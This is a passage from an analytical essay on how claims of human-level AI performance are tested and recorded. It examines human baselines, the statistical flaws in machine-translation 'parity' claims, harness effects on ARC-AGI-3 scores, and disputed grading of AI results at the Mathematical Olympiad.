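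Even that range depends on what Epoch chose to measure. FrontierMath covers more fields than any one mathematician knows, and Epoch chose problems to suit the participants because it wanted to compare reasoning, not breadth of knowledge. A random selection would probably have lowered the human scores. More time might have raised them. The model took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, while the participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. Later systems have scored far above all of these figures, on a benchmark whose errors Epoch has since corrected, so the choice of baseline now affects only the date of the milestone.

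### Common faults in human baselines

Epoch published enough detail for readers to challenge its baseline, which is less common than it should be. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examines the human scores behind several language tests, including SuperGLUE, where the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of ten tasks.

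On seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only 3% to 40% of the test that the systems took. The worst case was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, where people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. People scored 89%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. But with only 100 questions, the human score could easily be six points too high or too low, so the system's lead may be due to chance in which questions people got.

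The human score was also calculated differently across tasks. On most tasks it was a majority vote, usually of five workers, and on one it was an average of individual scores. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time would score higher than each worker but lower than the majority vote.

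Motivation varied too. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks the researchers found no declared rate. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead on the worst-paid task. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Researchers asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen whether a word had the same meaning in two short contexts, using six items from SuperGLUE. The majority disagreed with the official answer on three of the six. For example, the official answer is that "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 people thought the meanings differed and seven thought they matched. Six items are too few to give an error rate for the whole test, but they show that people can lose marks for a reasonable answer.

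The researchers concluded that there was no real evidence for or against superhuman language understanding. The systems they discussed are now outdated, but the criticisms still apply to any record of milestones that uses the old human scores, because a better model doesn't improve a human baseline of 100 questions.

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues carried out a wider review of human baselines across AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei also worked on, summarises the faults that the review documented. Samples were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit, people and models took different tests, and evaluators did not report the uncertainty in the human score. The ImageNet and SuperGLUE baselines show all three faults between them.

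Better reporting would let readers spot these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Under the standard, developers should also describe the resources those people had and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. People who keep a ledger of milestones could ask for the same facts before accepting an entry.

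### Levels based on how few people succeed

Reporting a baseline well still leaves its keeper with one average for one group. Romero and colleagues propose replacing it with a scale based on the whole world's population. The level of a task is

L = −log_B(p),

where *p* is the share of people who would succeed at it and *B* is the base of the logarithm. If the base is 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can do is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can do is at level 2. A milestone could then ask for tasks at level 4, which one person in 10,000 can do, without having to define an expert.

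One of their examples comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The question gives a formula relating the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute. Pupils must calculate the speed of a man whose pace is 0.80 metres, in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour. In the sample, 19% succeeded. If the same share of the world's population could do it, the level would be about 0.7. But the population includes small children and adults who have forgotten their algebra, and if the true share were 5%, the level would be 1.3.

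Nobody has given such questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to estimate the share of all people who would answer correctly. Each model receives the question, the success rate among the people tested and a description of those people. To check the method, the researchers had models predict a full sample's result from that of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

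The TIMSS result is worse than it sounds because the models seem to have added little or nothing, although the comparison is rough. Assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 13 points, and those unadjusted figures tracked the true results more closely than most of the models' predictions did. The predictions were moderately good for a cluster of countries that included the United States and England, but almost unrelated to the true results for another that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Morocco. Moving from one country to an international sample is also a much smaller step than moving from 15-year-olds to everyone alive.

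The scale is more convincing as a warning about existing difficulty ratings. The researchers started with written rubrics that rate tasks from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions, on the assumption that each step up makes success ten times rarer. Their estimates suggest that the factor is about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, a measure of how long the task takes a competent person. Roughly one person in 130 would then succeed at a task rated 3 for knowledge, but only one in 33,000 at a task rated 3 for volume, so treating the two ratings as equal in a ledger would be a serious error.

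Using everybody as the reference group also sets an easier target than using healthy, educated adults because, as the researchers acknowledge, the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. That is a good reason to publish the level and avoid the label "human level".

### Placing groups of people on a scale built for models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab started instead with a scale for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. The Lab added groups of people to the data as if each group were another model. It left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, so the results below apply mainly to technical and scientific tasks.

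| Group | Position on the scale | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5, the best model in the data, was at 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

One reader objected that these claims were clearly false, since average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that it was not claiming models could replace anyone, and that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored lower than the leading models. Both points are fair, because the table compares accuracy on questions with definite answers, but a heading such as "domain expert" can lead readers to think of a whole profession.

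Most groups' positions also rest on only two to four scores, so the Lab warns readers to treat the forecast with caution. One score for the committee of experts is Epoch's 35% on FrontierMath, the pooled result that Epoch considered too generous. When the Lab restored the benchmarks it had left out, the average human rose above the experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and hard for AI, while the experts had taken hard science tests. The scale defines difficulty by what AI models struggle with, so good scores on common-sense tests counted as high ability.

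A later version, from the end of August 2026, deals with this by using four scales instead of one. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models have probably passed every group of people. On long tasks that require a system to act, they are just reaching the level of the skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they have probably passed the average human but not the experts, whose level they are forecast to reach in spring 2027. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests, which nobody has run on the newest models, so it gives no useful comparison.

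Four scales are clearly better than one, because a single number could not show that a group was ahead on puzzles and behind on chemistry. But data is still scarce. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker have a score, so the method has to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of the ten runs of the analysis put the human groups in different places. The method places top performers below the models in science, although its only two scores for them come from a set of reasoning tasks and a geography game. The labels also changed between the first and second versions, with the Olympiad medallist who scored 90% on MATH going from "top performer" to "domain expert".

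### Whether the person should work alone

In most of these comparisons, the people have no help from AI. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often the wrong test. Developers try to do well on benchmarks, so benchmarks that pit a system against a person encourage them to build replacements for people. Such tests also give no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. The paper favours testing how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it.

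Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how well an AI works with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that making an AI more accurate could make its team less effective, because people found it hard to predict when a complex model would be wrong. They also cite findings that people working with AI appraised medical evidence better than either did alone, but that adding an AI teammate often weakens coordination and trust. As a first experiment, they propose testing four conditions on real problems from open-source software projects: a developer alone, an AI alone, and a developer and an AI working together either live or in turns. This design would keep the comparison between person and AI that ledgers use, and would also measure how well the two perform together, which ledgers leave out.

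The claim that benchmarks push companies towards replacing workers has less support. The paper draws on economic theory about what happens when technology replaces labour, but it offers little evidence that benchmarks, more than customers or costs, determine what companies build.

There are also good reasons to keep the solo comparison. The paper acknowledges that solo testing is fast and cheap, that it answers a different question, and that some systems, such as self-driving cars, must be tested on their own. Teams are harder to test because people differ in skill, motivation and experience of working with AI, which makes results difficult to reproduce.

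A person without AI also gives a ledger a fairly stable standard. A person with AI improves whenever the AI does, so "as good as a programmer with an assistant" would have been a much lower standard in 2023 than in 2026. If the person can use the system being tested, parity means that the person adds nothing to it. That would be an important milestone, but it is a different one and should have its own entry.

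An entry that compares a system with people working without AI can still allow those people the normal tools of their trade, list the tools, and exclude only generative AI, as Epoch did. The Microsoft study would have been a much better guide to how well doctors diagnose difficult cases if its physicians had been able to use a search engine and consult colleagues.

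## Testing for parity: the machine translation claims

After the keeper of a milestone list chooses which people to compare a system with, someone still has to run the test and decide how close the results must be to count as parity. The AI Index's entry for Chinese–English translation is based on Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity. Later that year, two groups of researchers repeated the comparison with different raters and rules, and both found the human translation was better.

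### Microsoft's claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) first defines parity intuitively, as a bilingual person judging a machine's translation to be equivalent to a human one. It then turns this into a statistical rule. People score machine and human translations of the same test set, and the machine is at parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the two sets of scores. The paper counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time.

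Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity did not mean the system translated better than people or without mistakes, and that it might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

The test set was 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly comparison of translation systems. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers to rate the translations. They saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, without the rest of the article, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Some of the translations were deliberately bad, which helped to expose careless raters.

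The main result combined three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences, with at least 1,827 ratings per system. These are the average scores, leaving out two similar Microsoft systems:

| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translation commissioned by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 |
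| Human translation supplied by WMT | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the research system and Microsoft's human translation was not statistically significant, so the result counted as parity. The system was significantly better than WMT's human translation, which Microsoft knew contained errors. Someone keeping count with WMT's translation as the baseline could therefore have recorded the result as better than human.

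Microsoft also ran the test on three other samples of sentences. The human translation scored higher than the same system on all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, but none of these leads was statistically significant with just over 600 ratings per system in each sample. Three leads in the same direction are weak evidence of a real gap, and a combined analysis would have had a better chance of detecting one. Hassan and colleagues chose not to combine the samples because this might have distorted how they standardised each rater's scores. They published all the ratings and translations, which allowed other researchers to check the claim.

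### Original texts, expert raters and context

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that only half of the test sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT's organisers had taken the other half from English news and translated it into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which could make it easier for a machine to translate.

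The researchers tested this on 49 articles containing 503 sentences. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human translation, Microsoft's system and Google Translate for each sentence, and could see the sentences before and after it. One of the three researchers completed only 18 articles. A statistical method called TrueSkill converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

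| Texts and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese originals, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese originals, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese originals, other raters | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Under Microsoft's definition, the system was at parity on the Chinese originals when non-translators judged it, but not when professionals did. The non-translators made more judgements, 2,088 against 1,785, so a lack of data does not explain why they found no significant difference. They were more tolerant of the machine's errors, and they agreed with each other less. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals scored 0.25 and the non-translators 0.13. Both figures are low, and there were only five raters, so the comparison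 between the two groups is suggestive at best.

The more damaging finding came from Microsoft's own ratings. When Toral and colleagues separated them by original language, the human translation led by about five points out of 100 on the Chinese originals, while the machine was slightly ahead on the English ones. The human lead was significant in an analysis restricted to the Chinese originals, but fell just short of significance in an analysis of all the ratings together (*p* = 0.06). Because this result used Microsoft's raters and scale, a change of method could not explain it.

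Some of the human translations were also poor. One English headline, "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles), had been translated into Chinese. The human translation back into English was "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professionals preferred it. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human translator was inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output, although Microsoft had told its translators to start from scratch.

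All the raters in this study could see the neighbouring sentences, so the study can't show how much difference context made. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, varied the context. They used only articles first written in Chinese. They hired professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole articles. Four translators judged which version conveyed the Chinese more accurately, and four others, who did not see the Chinese, judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

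| Question | Unit judged | Choices for the human version | Significant preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes |

Microsoft had asked its raters to judge the accuracy of single sentences, the only combination of criterion and text length for which the professionals also found no significant difference. Raters who see only one sentence cannot notice inconsistencies between sentences. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine, which translated one sentence at a time, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

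The evidence on accuracy is a little weaker than it looks, because the significance test treats the 178 choices as independent even though four people judged the same articles. Still, the preference for the human version grew with context on both questions. Together, the two studies make a strong case that the 2018 claim was wrong for Chinese news read as whole articles.

### The claims of 2019

WMT's organisers responded to some of these criticisms. In 2019 they used only texts written in the source language and showed sentences in their original order. But the raters were still crowd workers and machine translation researchers, and they saw one sentence at a time. The results led to three new claims: that a Facebook system was better than people at translating English into German, that it was at parity from English into Russian, and that several systems were at parity from German into English.

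Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested the best system in each case on about 300 sentences. Eight translators and six other bilingual people took part. They could see the neighbouring sentences and open the whole source article. These are the translators' verdicts, again leaving out ties:

| Direction | Claim in 2019 | Choices for the human version | What survived |
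|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than human | 222 of 432 (51%) | Parity |
| English to Russian | Parity | 499 of 905 (55%) | Nothing |
| German to English | Parity | 255 of 529 (48%) against one human translation, 325 of 544 (60%) against another | Parity with the weaker translation only |

In the German–English evaluation, WMT's raters judged the machine translation and a human translation by comparing each with a second human translation, the reference. The machine's wording was much closer to the reference than the other translator's was. Toral's translators compared the two human translations directly and preferred the one that was not the reference. The better translation had therefore probably lost marks for differing from the reference. The only non-translator who judged German–English preferred the machine translation to both human ones.

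Toral concedes that the samples were small. He suspects the English–German claim may have survived because the human translation was not as good as it could have been. He asks whether a system should have to match an average professional or, as in chess, a champion, though in translation it's hard to say who the champion is.

### Human translators in later WMT evaluations

Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and so have the tests. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 in which raters marked individual errors in each translation, including the human ones. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. For English–German, the only pair in all three years, a human translation came first in 2022 and 2023, but the two human versions in 2024 came sixth and ninth out of 19.

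The size of the field doesn't explain the change, because the earlier evaluations had nearly as many entrants. A human translation as good as the best system could still miss first place, though, because it has to beat every system to come first. Raters also found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair.

By 2025, WMT had dealt with most of the objections to the 2018 test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that used professional annotators, whole documents and only original source texts. The organisers used a program to select the news, speech and social media texts likely to be hardest for machines to translate. Even so, human translations were in the winning cluster for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the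 other models in 14. WMT has traditionally put translations in the same cluster when it finds no significant difference between them. By that rule, at least one system was significantly better than the human translators in the other nine pairs.

This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had, and it covers many more languages. One difference in conditions favoured the human translators. For spoken Czech, they worked from a corrected transcript, while the systems received the video and an automatic transcript with errors. The main doubt is still the quality of the human translations, because a system that beat the translation WMT obtained might not beat the best translator available.

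The 2025 results also show why a claim of parity needs human raters. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the leading systems. Many automatic measures compare a translation with a human reference, and they can miss errors in the reference. Kim and colleagues took correct references and swapped the names, for example by crediting a little-known artist's painting to Pablo Picasso. One widely used measure, chrF, then gave the same machine translation a higher score in 98% of cases. The two best measures made that mistake in about a quarter of cases.

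The 2026 results are due at a conference in Budapest in November, and they may be less useful for judging human parity. WMT (2026) announced that raters would compare translations side by side, using a method related to that of *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which people evaluate several translations at once. It also planned to encourage its human translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, and to have no human translation for many language pairs. For a related task on automatic scoring, WMT describes the references as machine output that people have edited, that software has selected and reviewed, or both. These plans make sense for comparing systems, but they remove the unaided human translations needed to support a parity claim. Anyone who wants to judge parity in 2026 may have to commission their own.

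### Why "no significant difference" is a poor definition

Microsoft's definition treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there isn't one, a fault that better raters and longer texts can't fix. Läubli and colleagues noted that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the definition does not require.

Suppose people answer 86% of the items in a test correctly and a system answers 82%. The observed difference is −4 percentage points. If each side answers *n* items, and the two sets of items are independent, the 95% interval for the true difference is approximately

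(*s* − *h*) ± 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*],

where *s* is the system's score and *h* is the human score. The interval is a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the result. If it includes zero, the difference is not significant.

With 100 items each, the interval runs from about −14 to +6 points. Because this includes zero, the system is at parity under the definition, even though people might be 14 points better. With 2,000 items each, the interval runs from about −6.3 to −1.7, which excludes zero, so the system is not at parity. The system fails the larger test with the same scores that passed the smaller one, even though the larger test rules out the largest gaps.

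The definition therefore makes parity easier to claim with a weak test. If the system really were four points worse than people, about 88% of tests with 100 items would show parity, but only about 7% of tests with 2,000 items would. A developer who wants to claim parity has a reason to stop testing early. Careless rating also makes parity easier to claim, because random errors make a real difference harder to detect.

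Rating whole documents improves the method but can also make parity easier to claim. Toral points out that it gives only one rating per document, leaving so little data that real differences are easy to miss. Läubli and colleagues still found a difference because the effect was large, but with a smaller effect, their method could have led to a false verdict of parity.

Very large tests have the opposite problem. With 100,000 items each, a difference of half a point would be statistically significant, so a system could fail because of a gap no user would notice.

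### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by using the ledger's margin, *m*. The system passes only if the whole interval lies above −*m*, so the developer has to provide enough data to rule out a shortfall larger than the margin. With a margin of seven points, the two tests give these results:

| | 100 items each | 2,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | −4 points | −4 points |
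| 95% interval | −14 to +6 | −6.3 to −1.7 |
| "No significant difference" | Parity | Not parity |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 7 points | Fails | Passes |

The small test fails because it can't rule out a shortfall of more than seven points. The ledger should describe this result as inconclusive, because the test doesn't show a shortfall that large either. The whole interval would have to lie below −7 to show that. The large test passes even though the system is significantly worse than people, because the shortfall is within the margin that the keeper had agreed to accept. Its entry should read "no more than seven points worse than people", since readers may take "parity" alone to mean equality.

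The formula needs adjusting for many real tests. If people and the system answer the same items, comparing them item by item usually gives a narrower interval. If several raters judge the same documents, their judgements are not fully independent, so the interval should be wider than the one the formula gives.

In Toral's results for 2019, the same simple method gives an interval for the translators' preference for the human version of about 47% to 56% for English–German and 52% to 58% for English–Russian. Only the German claim held up, because only the German interval includes 50%. Yet the intervals overlap, and the study had twice as many comparisons for Russian. With a margin, both systems would pass if the keeper accepted a preference for the human version of up to 60%, but neither would pass if the limit were 55%.

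Testing against a margin would not have fixed Microsoft's claim. If the ratings are treated as independent, the published scores imply an interval of very roughly −1 to +2 points for the main comparison. That interval is probably too narrow, because largely the same people rated the same sentences three times, but the system might well have passed with a margin of two or three points. The raters scored isolated sentences, half of them from texts first written in English, and more ratings of the same kind would have narrowed the interval without fixing either problem.

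### Who sets the margin

The ledger's keeper should set the margin, with advice from people who know the task and people whom mistakes would harm. For translation, these could be professional translators and the clients who rely on their work. The developer should not set it, because a wide margin makes its product look better.

How large a shortfall to allow should depend mainly on the consequences of errors. A shortfall of seven points means 70 more failures in every 1,000 items, which might be tolerable in hotel reviews but not in instructions for taking medicine. The keeper should also consider how much competent people differ from each other. If good translators typically score three points apart, requiring a system to come within one point of a particular translator would be too strict. The human translation that Microsoft commissioned scored 6.4 points higher than the one WMT supplied,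 but that gap would be a bad guide to how much competent translators differ, because Microsoft knew that WMT's translation contained errors.

One way to check a parity margin is to apply it to a system that everyone agrees is worse than people. Sogou's 2017 system trailed Microsoft's human translation by 6.2 points, so it would probably have counted as at parity under an eight-point margin, which would make that margin too wide for this test.

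The cost of testing is not a good reason to widen the margin. In the example above, an observed shortfall of four points would need about 1,150 items each to pass with a margin of seven points, but more than 10,000 with a margin of five. If the keeper can't run the larger test, the verdict should be "inconclusive". Publishing the difference and its interval would let readers who prefer another margin reach their own verdict.

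Choosing a margin does not settle whose judgement should count. Toral notes that most users of machine translation are not translators, and asks whether parity should mean that those users notice no difference, even if an experienced professional does. The ordinary reader's view may be enough for someone reading foreign news, but a publisher deciding whether to replace its translators needs the professional's view. A ledger can serve both by keeping two entries, each with its own raters and margin.

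## Checking how a result was obtained

Other researchers could overturn Microsoft's translation claim because the company had published its ratings and translations. Someone keeping a list of milestones often has less to work with, perhaps only a press release with a score. Before adding a result to the list, they should find out whether the questions were new to the system, what help it had, how many attempts and how much computing it used, who graded the answers, and who did which part of the work.

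### Whether the questions were new

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a developer finished training a system before the exam board released the questions, the system can't have memorised the answers. A model released in 2026 that gets full marks on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad might have memorised them, because companies posted their solutions to that paper online.

One of the Olympiad's main advantages as a test is that its problems are new each year. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that in 2026 technology companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to return their answers within a time limit. The systems are therefore very unlikely to have trained on those problems. But contestants may discuss the problems as soon as they leave the hall, and a system that can search the internet while it works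 could find those discussions, so the keeper should also ask whether the system was online.

Test organisers can reuse questions and keep them secret. But if they publish examples in the same format, developers can tune their systems to that type of question without seeing the secret questions or their answers.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is by trying things.

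On each turn, a model receives the state of the game, reasons about it and chooses an action. The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and a process called compaction condenses the record when it grows long.

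ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
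| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but effort doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores are 36 points apart, and the lowest score with the Provider Adapter is far above the highest with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. These are good reasons to use the Standard harness to compare AI systems with each other. But a parity milestone compares AI with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect, so someone keeping count of parity milestones could reasonably prefer it.

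A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built a maze solver for one game. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

OpenAI claimed that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test leaves almost no room for improvement. Its announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Kamradt's statement is about the number of actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer on 96% of levels. The baseline is fairly demanding, because it leaves out players who failed to finish a level. But Astra achieved this with the Provider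 Adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention, and a ledger entry based on it should. (ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.)

OpenAI had been arguing for this kind of harness since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He admits that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thinks this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the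 cost. Ledger keepers could adopt the same rule.

News reports soon began giving the result without mentioning the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3%, a better comparison for Astra's 99.9%, although OpenAI ran that test itself. OpenAI says Sol's score tripled, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the test may also have used different games.

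### Attempts and computing

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving any one Olympiad problem in a single attempt. It would solve all six problems in about one exam in 1,400. If it made ten attempts at each problem, and someone who could recognise a correct proof chose which one to submit, it would get all six right about 84% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The system would be no better at mathematics, but a person would have checked its proofs.

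Some systems check their own proofs. One is dots-note-3.0, which the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) tested on the 2026 Olympiad. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), a rather promotional article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the procedure. The model writes several candidate proofs, looks for gaps, revises the proofs and combines the results, and it can repeat the cycle before submitting an answer. As long as no person chooses between the drafts, this is the system's own work, much as rough drafts are a contestant's own work.

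The extra drafts still use computing power, so an entry should give the total used or its cost. A label such as "maximum effort" doesn't show either. With both harnesses, Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, perhaps because it needed fewer moves.

### Who graded the Olympiad answers

Companies have reported scores from the last three Olympiads that were obtained under quite different conditions. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions, with three problems in each.

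| Year and developer | Score out of 42 | Time and help | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Google DeepMind | 28 | Up to three days on a problem, after people had translated it into formal language | Outside the official process |
| 2025, Google DeepMind | 35 | Within the contestants' time limit, in ordinary language | By Olympiad coordinators, though critics dispute how official this was |
| 2025, OpenAI | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions, with no tools or internet | Arranged by OpenAI |
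| 2026, Xiaohongshu | 42 | An unspecified time limit, with Python but no human intervention | By the organisers, according to the company |
| 2026, Huawei | 42 | An unspecified time limit | By the organisers, according to one press report |

The 2024 result is sound evidence that the systems could solve four of the six problems, but not that they matched contestants under exam conditions.

In 2025 Google and OpenAI had the same score but different graders. Google took part in what The Express Tribune describes as the first official coordination of its kind between the Olympiad and some AI developers. In a statement released by Google and carried by Dawn (2025), the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the company's 35 points. OpenAI reportedly didn't enter, so the organisers could not verify its score, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International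 Math Olympiad*. Three former Olympiad medallists marked its proofs instead. The claim that its model kept to the time limit and used no tools also comes from OpenAI, in a statement by its researcher Alexander Wei that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the company's results had been "officially graded and certified" by experts and coordinators, the people who mark the Olympiad, in a post quoted by Simon Willison. One coordinator, sceptical of such claims, recalls in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives carried laptops around the closing party and asked coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally follow a confidential mark scheme, hear from team leaders and consult each other to keep marks consistent. *IMO 2025*, a blog post from July 2025, calls claims of official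 grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as using a process that all the officials have endorsed.

These objections are hard to reconcile with Dolinar's confirmation, unless some companies had a more formal review than others. They cast doubt on the procedure more than on the proofs. Both companies published their answers, so anyone with enough training can check them. A commenter who read three solutions from each company expected all six to get full marks.

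The coordinator also complained that contestants' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem, while companies can withhold bad results. Withholding them doesn't matter for a milestone that needs only one success, but it would badly distort any estimate of how often AI systems win gold.

Even proper grading would leave some questions open about how a result was obtained, because markers can judge only the written solution. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing used, any human involvement or whether the results were reproducible.

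### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42 on Mathematical Olympiad problems, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded its answers and that the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between them. The report adds that neither company had published enough detail to compare how much computing the models used or how many attempts they made.

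The evidence of official grading is weaker for Huawei. AFP attributes the claim of official grading only to Xiaohongshu, while Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) states that the organisers graded both systems. By early October 2026 the organisers did not appear to have publicly confirmed either score, so a ledger should attribute both scores to the companies. Xiaohongshu has at least publicly posted a proof for Problem 3.

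An entry for Xiaohongshu should also mention that its model used the programming language Python to help with its analysis. Contestants have no computer, and OpenAI said its system had no tools in 2025. The 2026 score is higher, but the conditions were less like the contestants'.

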